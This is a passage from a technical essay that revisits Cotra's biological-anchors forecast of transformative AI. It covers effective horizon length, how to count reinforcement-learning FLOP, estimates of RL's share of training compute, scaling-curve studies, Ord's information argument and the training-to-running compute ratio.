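If a is large, lengthening the horizon adds relatively few attempts at first. If a is 100 times b, for example, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 only about doubles the attempts, from 101b to 200b. Data needs grow in proportion to the horizon only once b × h is much bigger than a, and Hilton and colleagues doubted whether that happens in realistic tasks. A commenter in *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an online discussion of the paper, explains that this makes compute requirements lower than one would naively expect, but that the experiment doesn't account for how rare rewards can be, which might raise them again. The toy task also leaves out exploration,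 because the network never has to find a good strategy by chance before it can be rewarded for one.

So a forecaster can't determine H from a task's length alone. An hour-long task might have an effective horizon of much less than an hour, or of more than an hour if success is rare and depends on luck.

### What Cotra wrote about reinforcement learning in 2020

Cotra's framework included reinforcement learning from the start, and her main picture of a long-horizon training run uses it. She imagined many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years, with reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm favouring whatever earned the most reward. She hoped this would recreate the arms race that may have made human ancestors intelligent. Her small-scale example was an OpenAI experiment in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek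 and developed strategies that nobody had taught them.

The simulated world is optional. Cotra writes that a model could instead spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a person could then grade the result. The model would have to run thousands of times faster than a human, or training would take too long.

She also treated reinforcement learning as a way to shorten horizons. People who know which behaviour works best in the long run can reward it immediately, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Developers might not need much of this human feedback. If predicting people's approval is easier than earning it, a small network can learn to predict it and then score a large model far more often than people could.

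Her other proposal for shortening horizons is the closest to today's reasoning models. Someone who decides to sell a company can usually explain the decision in short steps. For example, the offer is good because it is more than the company is worth, and the company isn't worth more because it has too few users. Cotra suggested training a model to carry out short steps like these and running it repeatedly to build a long chain of deductions or a large search tree. Developers would then train the model to imitate the conclusion directly. This would turn a decision that depends on long reasoning into a short-horizon learning problem. DeepMind had trained AlphaZero, its chess and Go program, in much the same way, by having the network imitate the results of its own slow search.

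Reasoning models also chain short verbal steps, as in the first half of this plan, but their usual training method differs from the plan's in two ways that matter for the formula.

The feedback usually covers the whole chain, so when the final answer scores well, the training algorithm makes every token in the attempt more likely, including those in useless detours. That brings back the credit-assignment problem that Hilton and colleagues studied, so the horizon of one data point may be as long as the whole attempt. In Cotra's plan, by contrast, the model would learn from each step or each conclusion separately.

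The trained model also keeps reasoning at length. Cotra wanted to train the next version of a model on the results of a slow process, so that it could reach the same conclusions in one step and start its own chains of reasoning from there. Her plan uses the compute for long thinking during training, whereas a reasoning model has to think at length again for every new question. Developers sometimes train models to imitate successful chains of reasoning, which is closer to her plan, but those models learn to write out the chain instead of going straight to its conclusion.

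Cotra gave several more reasons to expect short horizons. One was that skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones, as a model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some support from experiments on Sudoku, a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour and web navigation. Long tasks made training harder, but agents trained on shorter versions could often handle longer ones with no further training. Training was also more stable when an agent could bundle several steps into one action or work towards subgoals. But these tasks are small and tidy, and skills may not carry over in the same way from an afternoon's work to a year's.

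### Mixing horizons

Any large training run teaches skills with different horizons. A strategy-game player needs reflexes at every moment and a plan for the whole match. Cotra imagines an agent with a complicated body that must learn to move, which takes practice with a horizon of one step, and must also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If learning to move takes N data points and learning to go left takes M, the effective horizon of the whole problem is the average:

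H = (N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

"Keep going left" is a very simple rule, so M might be tiny. With a million data points for moving and 100 for direction, H is about 2.

She thought OpenAI's Dota 2 system might be a real case. By her account, a game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system became strong with a horizon of only about 2 minutes because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

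How the average would come out for a transformative model was an open question, and Cotra describes three views that she had heard.

On one view, most training has a short horizon. Predicting the next piece of data gives a model feedback at every step and teaches it concepts it can apply almost anywhere after a little extra training. The automated customer-service agent from her report fits this view. Its horizon could be as long as a phone call, but she guessed it would be much shorter, because much of what the model has to learn is how to write sensible English, which has a horizon of about one token.

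Others think long-horizon training dominates, particularly the training that would let a model learn new skills efficiently over months. If a share p of the data points must have a long horizon, the average horizon H is at least p times that length, however short the rest are. For example, if 1% of data points have a one-year horizon, H is at least 3.7 days.

The third possibility is that the amount of data needed falls as the horizon grows, because short-horizon skills partly transfer to longer tasks. Cotra models this with ten timescales, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times longer than the one before. A share q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, a share q of what remains goes to the next, and so on, until the longest gets whatever is left. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

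The result is so sensitive to q because each step up multiplies the length of a data point by 10 and the number of data points by 1 − q. When q is below 0.9, the longer timescales take up more of the total time than the shorter ones, and above 0.9 they take up less. At exactly 0.9 the effective horizon is only about 9 seconds, but nobody knows q nearly that precisely.

Cotra began her research leaning towards the view that long horizons dominate and ended it very uncertain. She thought differing intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to. On the short-horizon view, we would expect pretraining followed by a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning, so the size of the reinforcement-learning stage is worth measuring carefully.

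### Counting the FLOP in a reinforcement-learning run

An ordinary network with P parameters uses each one for about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2P FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute, or 4P FLOP. Pretraining therefore takes about 6P FLOP per token.

In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write the text. Generating a token costs 2P, and training on it afterwards costs the usual 6P. Hilton and colleagues count their runs in the same way, including both the attempts and the updates. The total for a run is

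RL FLOP ≈ 2P × (tokens generated) + 6P × (tokens trained on) + scoring

If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the total is 8P per token plus scoring. If the developer discards three-quarters of the rollouts, perhaps because the problems were too easy or too hard to teach the model anything, the total falls to 3.5P per generated token, and generation makes up more than half of that.

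Scoring takes almost no compute when a program only has to compare a number with the correct answer. If a second model of the same size reads every rollout, it adds another 2P per token. A simulated world can take more compute to run than the model that acts in it. Hilton and colleagues account for this by treating the environment as extra parameters, and conclude that it is usually wasteful to train a model that takes much less compute to run than its environment, at least when training from scratch. The count also leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier tokens. That compute grows as rollouts get longer.

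For each subjective second of training, Cotra's formula counts only F, the compute needed to run the model, and leaves out the backward pass. Including it would raise her totals by a factor of 3 for pretraining and 4 for reinforcement learning, which is small compared with the nine orders of magnitude of uncertainty about H.

A more practical difficulty is that FLOP used to generate text take more chip time than other FLOP. When a model trains on existing text, the chip can process thousands of tokens at once, so it reads each parameter from memory once and uses it thousands of times. When a model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, so for a single rollout the chip reads every parameter from memory to produce one token and performs only two operations with each parameter.

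A modern AI chip can do several hundred operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a chip generating one rollout at a time would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Developers therefore generate hundreds of rollouts side by side, but each rollout needs its own stored record of its text so far, and long rollouts fill up the chip's memory. Rollouts also finish at different times, and chips may sit idle until the longest one is done.

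Suppose that generation gets a fifth as many FLOP per second out of a chip as training does. The 2P for generation then takes as long as 10P of training would, and the 8P total takes as much chip time as 16P of training. Generation is a quarter of the FLOP but more than 60% of the cost. In the affordability calculation, D(Y), the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, would be half as large for this reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A forecaster who uses a single price for both will underestimate the cost of reinforcement learning.

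### A worked example

These inputs are invented but meant to be roughly the size of a large modern training run. A developer pretrains a model that uses 2e11 parameters per token on 2e13 tokens. The developer then generates 1e8 rollouts of 50,000 tokens each and trains on each rollout once. Scoring takes no compute.

- Pretraining costs 6 × 2e11 × 2e13 = 2.4e25 FLOP.
- The rollouts contain 1e8 × 50,000 = 5e12 tokens.
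- Reinforcement learning costs 8 × 2e11 × 5e12 = 8e24 FLOP, a quarter of the total.

The two stages add up to 3.2e25 FLOP, which the forecaster can compare directly with R after converting it to 2020 terms.

The harder question is whether 1e8 rollouts are enough. Suppose that each rollout is one data point, because the model gets a single score at the end. At a quarter of a subjective second per token, a rollout lasts 12,500 subjective seconds, or about three and a half hours, which falls in Cotra's medium-horizon range. For a model of this size, her formula gives

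1700 × (2e11)^0.8 ≈ 1.9e12 data points

The formula requires about 19,000 times as many rollouts as the 1e8 the developer generated. Generating and training on the required number would take about 1.5e29 FLOP. Pretraining, however, used ten times as many data points as the formula requires, because each token counts as one data point.

Averaging the two stages gives a completely different impression. Pretraining took 5e12 subjective seconds and reinforcement learning 1.25e12, which is a fifth of the total time. Dividing the total time by the total number of data points gives

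H = (5e12 + 1.25e12) / (2e13 + 1e8) ≈ 0.31 subjective seconds

Without any reinforcement learning, the effective horizon H would have been 0.25. Three-and-a-half-hour tasks made up a fifth of the model's experience but barely raised H, because only one data point in 200,000 was a rollout.

To use Cotra's formula as intended, the forecaster decides what horizon the task requires and then calculates how much training will be enough. The average horizon of a training run doesn't show what the task requires, because it only describes what the developer did, and even a failed run has an average. The average therefore doesn't show that the model has learned everything it needs with a horizon of a third of a second.

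The figure of 1.9e12 rollouts is no better as an estimate, because it is for a network that starts with random parameters and learns everything, including English, from one score every 50,000 tokens. In practice, developers pretrain language models first, so the number of rollouts required depends on how much is left to learn after pretraining. Different assumptions about that give very different results.

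| Assumption | Rollouts required | Compared with the 1e8 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns everything from rollouts | 1.9e12 | 19,000 times as many |
| Long-horizon skill takes as many parameters as the genome has bytes, 7.5e8 | 2.1e10 | 210 times as many |
| 1% of the formula's data points must be rollouts | 1.9e10 | 190 times as many |
| Long-horizon skill takes about 900,000 parameters | 1e8 | The same |

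The genome row follows Cotra's suggestion that the genome might measure the size of the "hard core" of long-horizon behaviour. She was somewhat sceptical even of this use, because if a mouse-sized model needed only a genome's worth of hour-long data points to learn new games quickly, training one would have cost a few million dollars in 2020, and she thought researchers would probably have done it already.

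The last row shows that for the invented run to be large enough, long-horizon skill would have to fit in less than a two-hundred-thousandth of the model's parameters. Even such a small fraction could be enough if the model already has the knowledge and reinforcement learning mostly teaches it when to use it, as with the agent that only has to learn to keep going left.

The performance of early reasoning models is evidence against the first row. By Epoch AI's estimates, reasoning training added less than 20% to their training compute but improved performance roughly as much as tripling that compute would have. Such a gain would be very unlikely if the models had needed to learn everything from rollouts. Hilton and colleagues estimated that their Dota 2 networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person to reach the same level, but they expected a smaller gap for networks that had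 already learned useful representations. None of their networks were pretrained, so they couldn't measure how much smaller it would be. The evidence from reasoning models is also limited, because answering science questions is very different from running a project for a year.

Epoch AI reaches a similar verdict on the horizon rule in general. Applied directly to a long task, the rule will overestimate the compute required, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks and use a small amount of long-horizon data at the end. The author proposes splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon:

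training FLOP = F × H_pre × D_pre + F × H_RL × D_RL

Here D_pre and D_RL are the numbers of data points in pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now has its own term, which a forecaster can fill in for any past run. For a future model, K·P^α is a reasonable guess at D_pre, but there is no comparable rule for D_RL, which depends on what pretraining has already taught the model. The author thought fairly simple experiments could help clarify the phased version, but had not run them. He leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had often found ways to turn long-horizon tasks into short-horizon learning problems.

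## How much reinforcement-learning compute is spent and what it buys

A forecaster who gives reinforcement learning its own term in the formula must estimate the size of that term. In 2024, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of the compute in most training runs. By mid-2025, one developer claimed to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

### Why developers moved their spending

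Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from using a million times more compute for pretraining. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, wrote in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that developers had scaled up pretraining little since then. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI soon retired it. By late 2024, there were reports that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains.

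In early 2025, reinforcement learning cost little compared with pretraining. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes a January 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on reinforcement learning instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the figure to hundreds of millions and billions. That tenfold increase would add less than 1% to the cost of a $100 million pretraining run.

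OpenAI may have relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning for a while. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training alone.

Some of the new spending goes to reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and software that a model practises on, rather than to compute. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on these environments. Cotra's affordability calculation does not account for this kind of spending.

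### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published more about its reasoning models than most developers, but its figures are still hard to interpret. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. For the closely related R1, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning generated 2 trillion tokens and used 6e23 FLOP, or about 20% of pretraining compute.

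Epoch AI's estimate of 20% of pretraining compute looks too high. DeepSeek's chips can perform at most about 1e15 operations per second, so R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours would come to only 3.6e23 FLOP at full speed. Reinforcement learning runs much slower than that. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that it reaches 5% to 20% of a chip's top speed, and uses an even lower range in an appendix. At 5% to 20%, R1-Zero's run used 2e22 to 7e22 FLOP, or 0.6% to 2.4% of pretraining. R1's run would need to have been at least eight times as long as R1-Zero's to reach Epoch AI's figure.

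OpenAI has said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean reinforcement-learning compute. OpenAI's chart supports that reading, because the earliest version of o1 on it used one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3 and still scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total training could hardly have done that. OpenAI has not disclosed absolute amounts, so outside figures are guesses. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* puts reinforcement-learning compute at about 1% of pretraining compute for the first reasoning models and uses 10% for o3 as an illustration.

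Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning needed much less reinforcement-learning compute because their developers first trained them on reasoning that other models had written. Their low figures are therefore weak evidence of how much compute it takes to reach a new level of ability.

The claim of parity comes from xAI, whose July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 included a chart that appeared to show as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close.

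The highest claims in 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) states that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of compute went into "additional training and RL", a category that may include further pretraining on code. But Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, another company's open model, and a developer that starts from an existing pretrained model will naturally use most of its own compute on the later stages.

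Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, has published enough about a model it pretrained itself to allow a rough comparison of reinforcement-learning and pretraining compute. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the Pro version, which uses 42 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 7.6e24 FLOP. If Xiaomi paid $2 per GPU-hour for chips like DeepSeek's and got 5% to 20% of their top speed, reinforcement learning took between 2e23 and 9e23 FLOP, or 3% to 12% of the pretraining compute.

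| Model | Reinforcement-learning compute as a share of pretraining compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | About 1% | Estimated, very roughly |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75% | Measured, in GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 20%, probably too high | Estimated |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Under 1% | Estimated from measured GPU-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 0.01% | Estimated |
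| o3 (2025) | Perhaps 10% | Share estimated; tenfold increase over o1 claimed |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100% | Claimed |
| Composer 1.5 (2026) | Over 100%, counting all post-training | Claimed |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Up to 570%, counting all additional training | Claimed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (2026) | 3% to 12% | Estimated from the developer's stated cost |

Reinforcement learning takes a larger share of spending than of FLOP, because generating rollouts uses chips inefficiently. If pretraining runs chips at 25% of their top speed and reinforcement learning runs them at 10%, a developer who splits FLOP equally between the two spends 71% of the budget on reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's accounts suggest a similar inefficiency. Generating rollouts took 43.8% of its reinforcement-learning cost, training on them took 43.5%, and grading took the rest. Training needs three times as many FLOP per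 token as generation, so if Xiaomi trained on each token once, a dollar spent on generation bought about a third as many FLOP as a dollar spent on training.

These shares describe only the final training run, which accounts for a minority of developers' research and development spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. Nobody has published how much of that went to reinforcement learning.

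### What the experiments found

Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large systematic study of how language models improve with more reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems for testing and had the model attempt each one 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of attempts that succeeded:

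p(C) = p_0 + (p_max − p_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here p_0 is the pass rate near the start, p_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, C is reinforcement-learning compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B is the steepness.

The curve predicted longer runs well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its prediction for 100,000 was close to the actual results. For a larger model, they predicted a 45,000-hour run from its first 16,000 hours. These results are impressive for such an unstable kind of training, but they extend the curve by a factor of less than three, while Cotra's forecast covers many orders of magnitude.

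Different training recipes had different ceilings. ScaleRL, which Khatri and colleagues assembled from existing methods, levelled off at a pass rate of about 61%, higher than the other published recipes they tested. In an earlier recipe, doing the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain too large to be explained by the variation of about two percentage points between repeated runs. Many other changes only helped the model approach its ceiling faster, and some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones.

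Larger models and longer reasoning also raised the best performance that training could reach. A run with a 32,000-token limit improved more slowly at first than one with a 14,000-token limit but eventually overtook it. The larger model passed the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

Later studies also find regularities, but they depend on more conditions. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) derives rules for dividing compute between more problems and more attempts at each. A developer with enough compute for only a few training steps should add problems, while one with enough for many should add attempts. The best number of attempts per problem eventually levels off at a point that depends on the model, dataset size and problem difficulty.

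*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates further, to runs with up to 100 times more compute. It studies agents trained on two video games, and language models may behave differently. Ratings of relative skill were much easier to predict than average game scores. In one of the games, Craftax, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

Developers' own results show continuing gains at larger scales. Xiaomi's Pro model improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, as reinforcement-learning spending rose to $2.6 million. Its smaller Flash model improved from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Neither model's scores had clearly levelled off, but these were single runs on the kind of tasks the company had trained for.

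OpenAI's published curves are much flatter than ScaleRL's. Ord reads them as showing that a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. In the S-shaped formula, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, that corresponds to a B of about 0.3. With ScaleRL's B of about 2, the same rise would take only four times the compute.

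The two results come from different models and tests, so the gap between them does not measure progress in algorithms. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) still takes ScaleRL's steeper curve as a sign that better methods could improve on OpenAI's early returns. It argues that OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and that a few points read off a company's chart are weak evidence for the 10,000-fold figure.

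### What a ceiling would mean for the forecast

Solving the formula for compute gives the amount needed to reach a chosen pass rate p:

C = C_mid × ((p − p_0) / (p_max − p))^(1/B)

As with the S-shaped curves for pretraining, no amount of compute reaches the ceiling. When B is 2, a model achieves half of its total possible gain at C_mid, 99% at ten times C_mid and 99.99% at a hundred times, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 1% of the total.

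Cotra's framework adds up training FLOP as if they were interchangeable. Suppose a developer has used 1e26 FLOP for pretraining and 1e26 for reinforcement learning, and the model is close to its ceiling. Adding 8e26 FLOP of reinforcement learning would raise the total fivefold, to 1e27. The framework would count the run as five times closer to a transformative model, but the fitted curve would predict hardly any improvement.

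The framework can still work if developers raise the ceiling as they spend more. They can pretrain a larger model, allow longer rollouts, write harder problems or improve the recipe, and each change starts a new curve. The forecast depends on the best performance anyone can get for each total amount of compute, which could rise smoothly even if every individual curve flattens. Khatri and colleagues' larger model is encouraging, but they tested only two model sizes, which cannot establish such a trend, and they leave the relationship between pretraining compute and reinforcement learning to future work. Some of the flattening may also come from the test, since a pass rate on a fixed set of problems cannot exceed 100%.

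*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines what performance developers can attain after post-training from a given amount of pretraining. Models with similar training FLOP can differ greatly in reasoning and instruction following. Instead of using a single compute total, a forecaster could treat pretraining as setting a limit on performance and later training as determining how close a model gets to it.

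### Ord's information argument

Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. He compares the most a model could learn from each token of pretraining with the most it could learn from each token of reinforcement learning.

1. In pretraining, every token is a small lesson. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits for most of training.
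2. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model gets at most 1 bit for a whole rollout.
3. Rollouts are long. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem and a later version used about 23,000, so training on such problems yields less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens.
4. Longer tasks make it worse. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, which would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens.

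By these figures, pretraining offers 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning. Ord himself summarizes the advantage as a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training. The extra compute for generating rollouts barely affects the comparison.

He checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which has about 1e12 parameters. Those parameters take up roughly 3e13 bits, and OpenAI trained the model on about 1e13 tokens, so it can store about 3 bits per token.

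The limit of 1 bit applies only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

−p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

The result of a pass/fail attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Training a model to be highly reliable is therefore especially inefficient, because nearly every attempt succeeds and each result provides little information.

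In Xiaomi's run, each training step used about 25,000 rollouts totaling around 3 billion tokens. Pass-or-fail scores for those rollouts would contain at most 3 kilobytes of information, while pretraining on the same number of tokens would offer more than a gigabyte, at 3 bits per token.

The argument closely resembles Cotra's reasoning about effective horizon length, since in both, each lesson takes more compute as tasks get longer. But this can explain why OpenAI's curve is so flat only if rollouts get longer during training. If every lesson took 30,000 times as much compute throughout, the curve would move sideways on a logarithmic scale and keep its slope. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, for example, 100 times the compute gives only ten times the steps, and the slope is halved.

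### How much the missing bits matter

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he acknowledges that the argument may be much weaker than it first seems, because some bits of information are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is almost always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining goes into predicting details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

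Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout by scoring partial success. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could carry up to 32 bits but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. In practice, denser scoring can greatly reduce compute. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents, which search for information and write up what they find, using detailed marking criteria drawn from evidence. Training took 140 steps, compared with 1,900 for an earlier system, and used about one-thirteenth as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the marking criteria may not explain the whole reduction.

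Detailed scoring takes extra compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that a developer who uses a model to check intermediate reasoning has less compute left for rollouts. Xiaomi had a grader compare the solutions to each problem, including those that passed every test. The grader took 12.7% of the reinforcement-learning budget, which is modest if it makes each rollout much more informative. Detailed scoring also requires recognising partial success, which is easier for a research report than for a business decision whose effects appear a year later.

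The best reply to Ord is that early reasoning models suggest a pretrained model does not have to learn everything from rollouts. If a model can already carry out a million different strategies, picking the right one takes only 20 bits of information. This fits Khatri and colleagues' finding that a larger model needs less reinforcement learning. Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor got better results from reinforcement learning after lowering the model's pretraining loss. On this view, reinforcement learning depends on knowledge from pretraining and cannot replace pretraining for long.

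Ord thinks reasoning models succeed because reinforcement learning produces deep skill in whatever developers train for, while pretraining spreads improvement across thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. He therefore expects fewer surprising new abilities from models that improve mainly through reinforcement learning.

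The published gains do not settle this, because Xiaomi's models improved at coding, office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity, all areas in which the company had trained them. Breadth matters to Cotra's forecast because she expected a transformative model to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. If Ord is right, a developer could spend a great deal on reinforcement learning, get excellent scores on the skills it chose to train, and still be far from such a model.

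### Whether the gains could happen only once

However well reinforcement learning works, its early growth was possible only because it started small. If r is the ratio of reinforcement-learning compute to pretraining compute, total training compute is 1 + r times pretraining compute. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 9% to the total, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 82%. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated in late 2025 that developers had already increased reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling total training costs. Another million-fold increase would multiply those total costs by a million.

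Epoch AI expected growth to slow for the same reason. The tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute from o1 to o3 took four months, but once reinforcement learning takes up much of a training run, its compute can grow only about as fast as that of the largest runs, or roughly 4x a year. At that rate a tenfold increase takes 20 months. If progress depended only on reinforcement-learning compute, it would slow about fivefold.

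Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) notes that the length of task that models could complete in METR's tests had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024. The author thought that a single jump at the release of o3, then a return to near the older pace, could explain the faster doubling. He also thought that returns might diminish if developers kept adding reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model.

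The predicted slowdown has not appeared so far in 2026. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at about 16 points a year. METR's tests are less useful for this comparison, since METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure the newest models.

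The index is evidence against the prediction that progress would fall back sharply once reinforcement learning became expensive, but it does not show that the returns to reinforcement learning have held up. Developers may have reached parity later than Ord expected, and most have not said whether they have reached it. They have also improved their algorithms and training tasks and let models think for longer. Pretraining may be contributing again, since SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its earlier problems with it.

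For Cotra's calculation, the limit on the growth of reinforcement-learning compute matters more than the source of the recent gains. While reinforcement learning used a small share of a training run's compute, developers could increase it much faster than her budget for a training run grew. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as that budget. Extending the tenfold jumps of 2024 and 2025 would soon put spending on reinforcement learning above what her framework allows for the entire run.

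## What "cheap to run" means in the framework

Cotra's calculation has no entry for the compute that a trained model uses when it thinks longer about each task. The omission is reasonable if a transformative model would be cheap to run, but that phrase covers four separate claims:

1. One copy of the model uses about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.
2. Training the model takes vastly more computation than running one copy.
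3. Training fixes what the model can do.
4. Whoever can pay for the training can therefore run enough copies to transform the economy.

Cotra explicitly estimates the running rate, and the gap between training and running follows from her formula. The other two claims are implicit in her 2020 draft. She gives each kind of model a single training requirement, which assumes that the finished model has a single level of ability. She also dates the transformation from when someone can afford the training, which assumes that the copies would then pay for themselves.

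*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, by Cotra and Piper, later made the claim about copies explicit. It says that a lab that trains AI able to replace all its employees could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. For a lab of 1,000 people, that means 100 million workers.

### The speed of one copy

The 1e16 FLOP is for a model working at human speed, which Cotra settled on as 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second for a network. A synapse fires about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token per pass would need a few passes a second to keep up. Ordinary human reaction time is about 250 milliseconds, and fighter pilots get close to 100, so matching them would take 4 to 10 passes a second.

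At 2 FLOP per parameter in each pass, a model with Cotra's 3e14 parameters would use 2.4e15 FLOP per second to process 4 tokens a second. That is about a quarter of her figure, so her estimate leaves some room for a faster model or an architecture that uses more compute.

Human speed is only a counting convention. A copy running at 100 times human speed uses 1e18 FLOP per real second but still 1e16 FLOP per subjective second.

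A model that uses 1e16 FLOP per subjective second is cheap to run only compared with what it costs to train. An hour of its work takes 3.6e19 FLOP, which would cost $360 at Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar.

### The training-to-running ratio

Dividing Cotra's training formula, F × H × K·P^α, by the running rate F gives

training FLOP / running FLOP per subjective second = H × K·P^α subjective seconds

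The running rate cancels out, leaving the number of data points multiplied by the length of each, which is the model's total experience in training. So a developer who then runs the model with as much compute as training used gets as many years of work as the model had years of experience.

The short-horizon network's median requirement is 1e31 FLOP. Dividing by 1e16 FLOP per second gives 1e15 seconds, or about 32 million copy-years. A copy-year is one copy running for a year at human speed.

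| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Copy-years that the same compute would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 32 million |
| Genome | 3e33 | 9.5 billion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 95 billion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 320 trillion |

These numbers are so large because machines need so much experience. By contrast, the lifetime anchor, before Cotra adjusts it, describes a model that learns as efficiently as a person and trains on 1e24 FLOP. At the brain's rate of 1e15 FLOP/s, the same compute would run only one copy for 32 years. If researchers found a way to train models on a human amount of experience, running a workforce of copies would take much more compute than training the model.

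Counting the backward pass, which Cotra's formula omits, would raise the copy-years three- or fourfold.

Algorithmic progress can lower the ratio by much more. If the compute needed to train a short-horizon model halves every 2.5 years, training one in 2035 would take 1/64 as much as in 2020. The effect on the ratio depends on whether better algorithms reduce only training compute or also the compute needed to run the model.

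- If they save only training compute, for instance because better data teaches the model more per token, the running rate stays at 1e16 and the 32 million copy-years fall to 500,000.
- If they save the same proportion of both, the ratio stays at 32 million.
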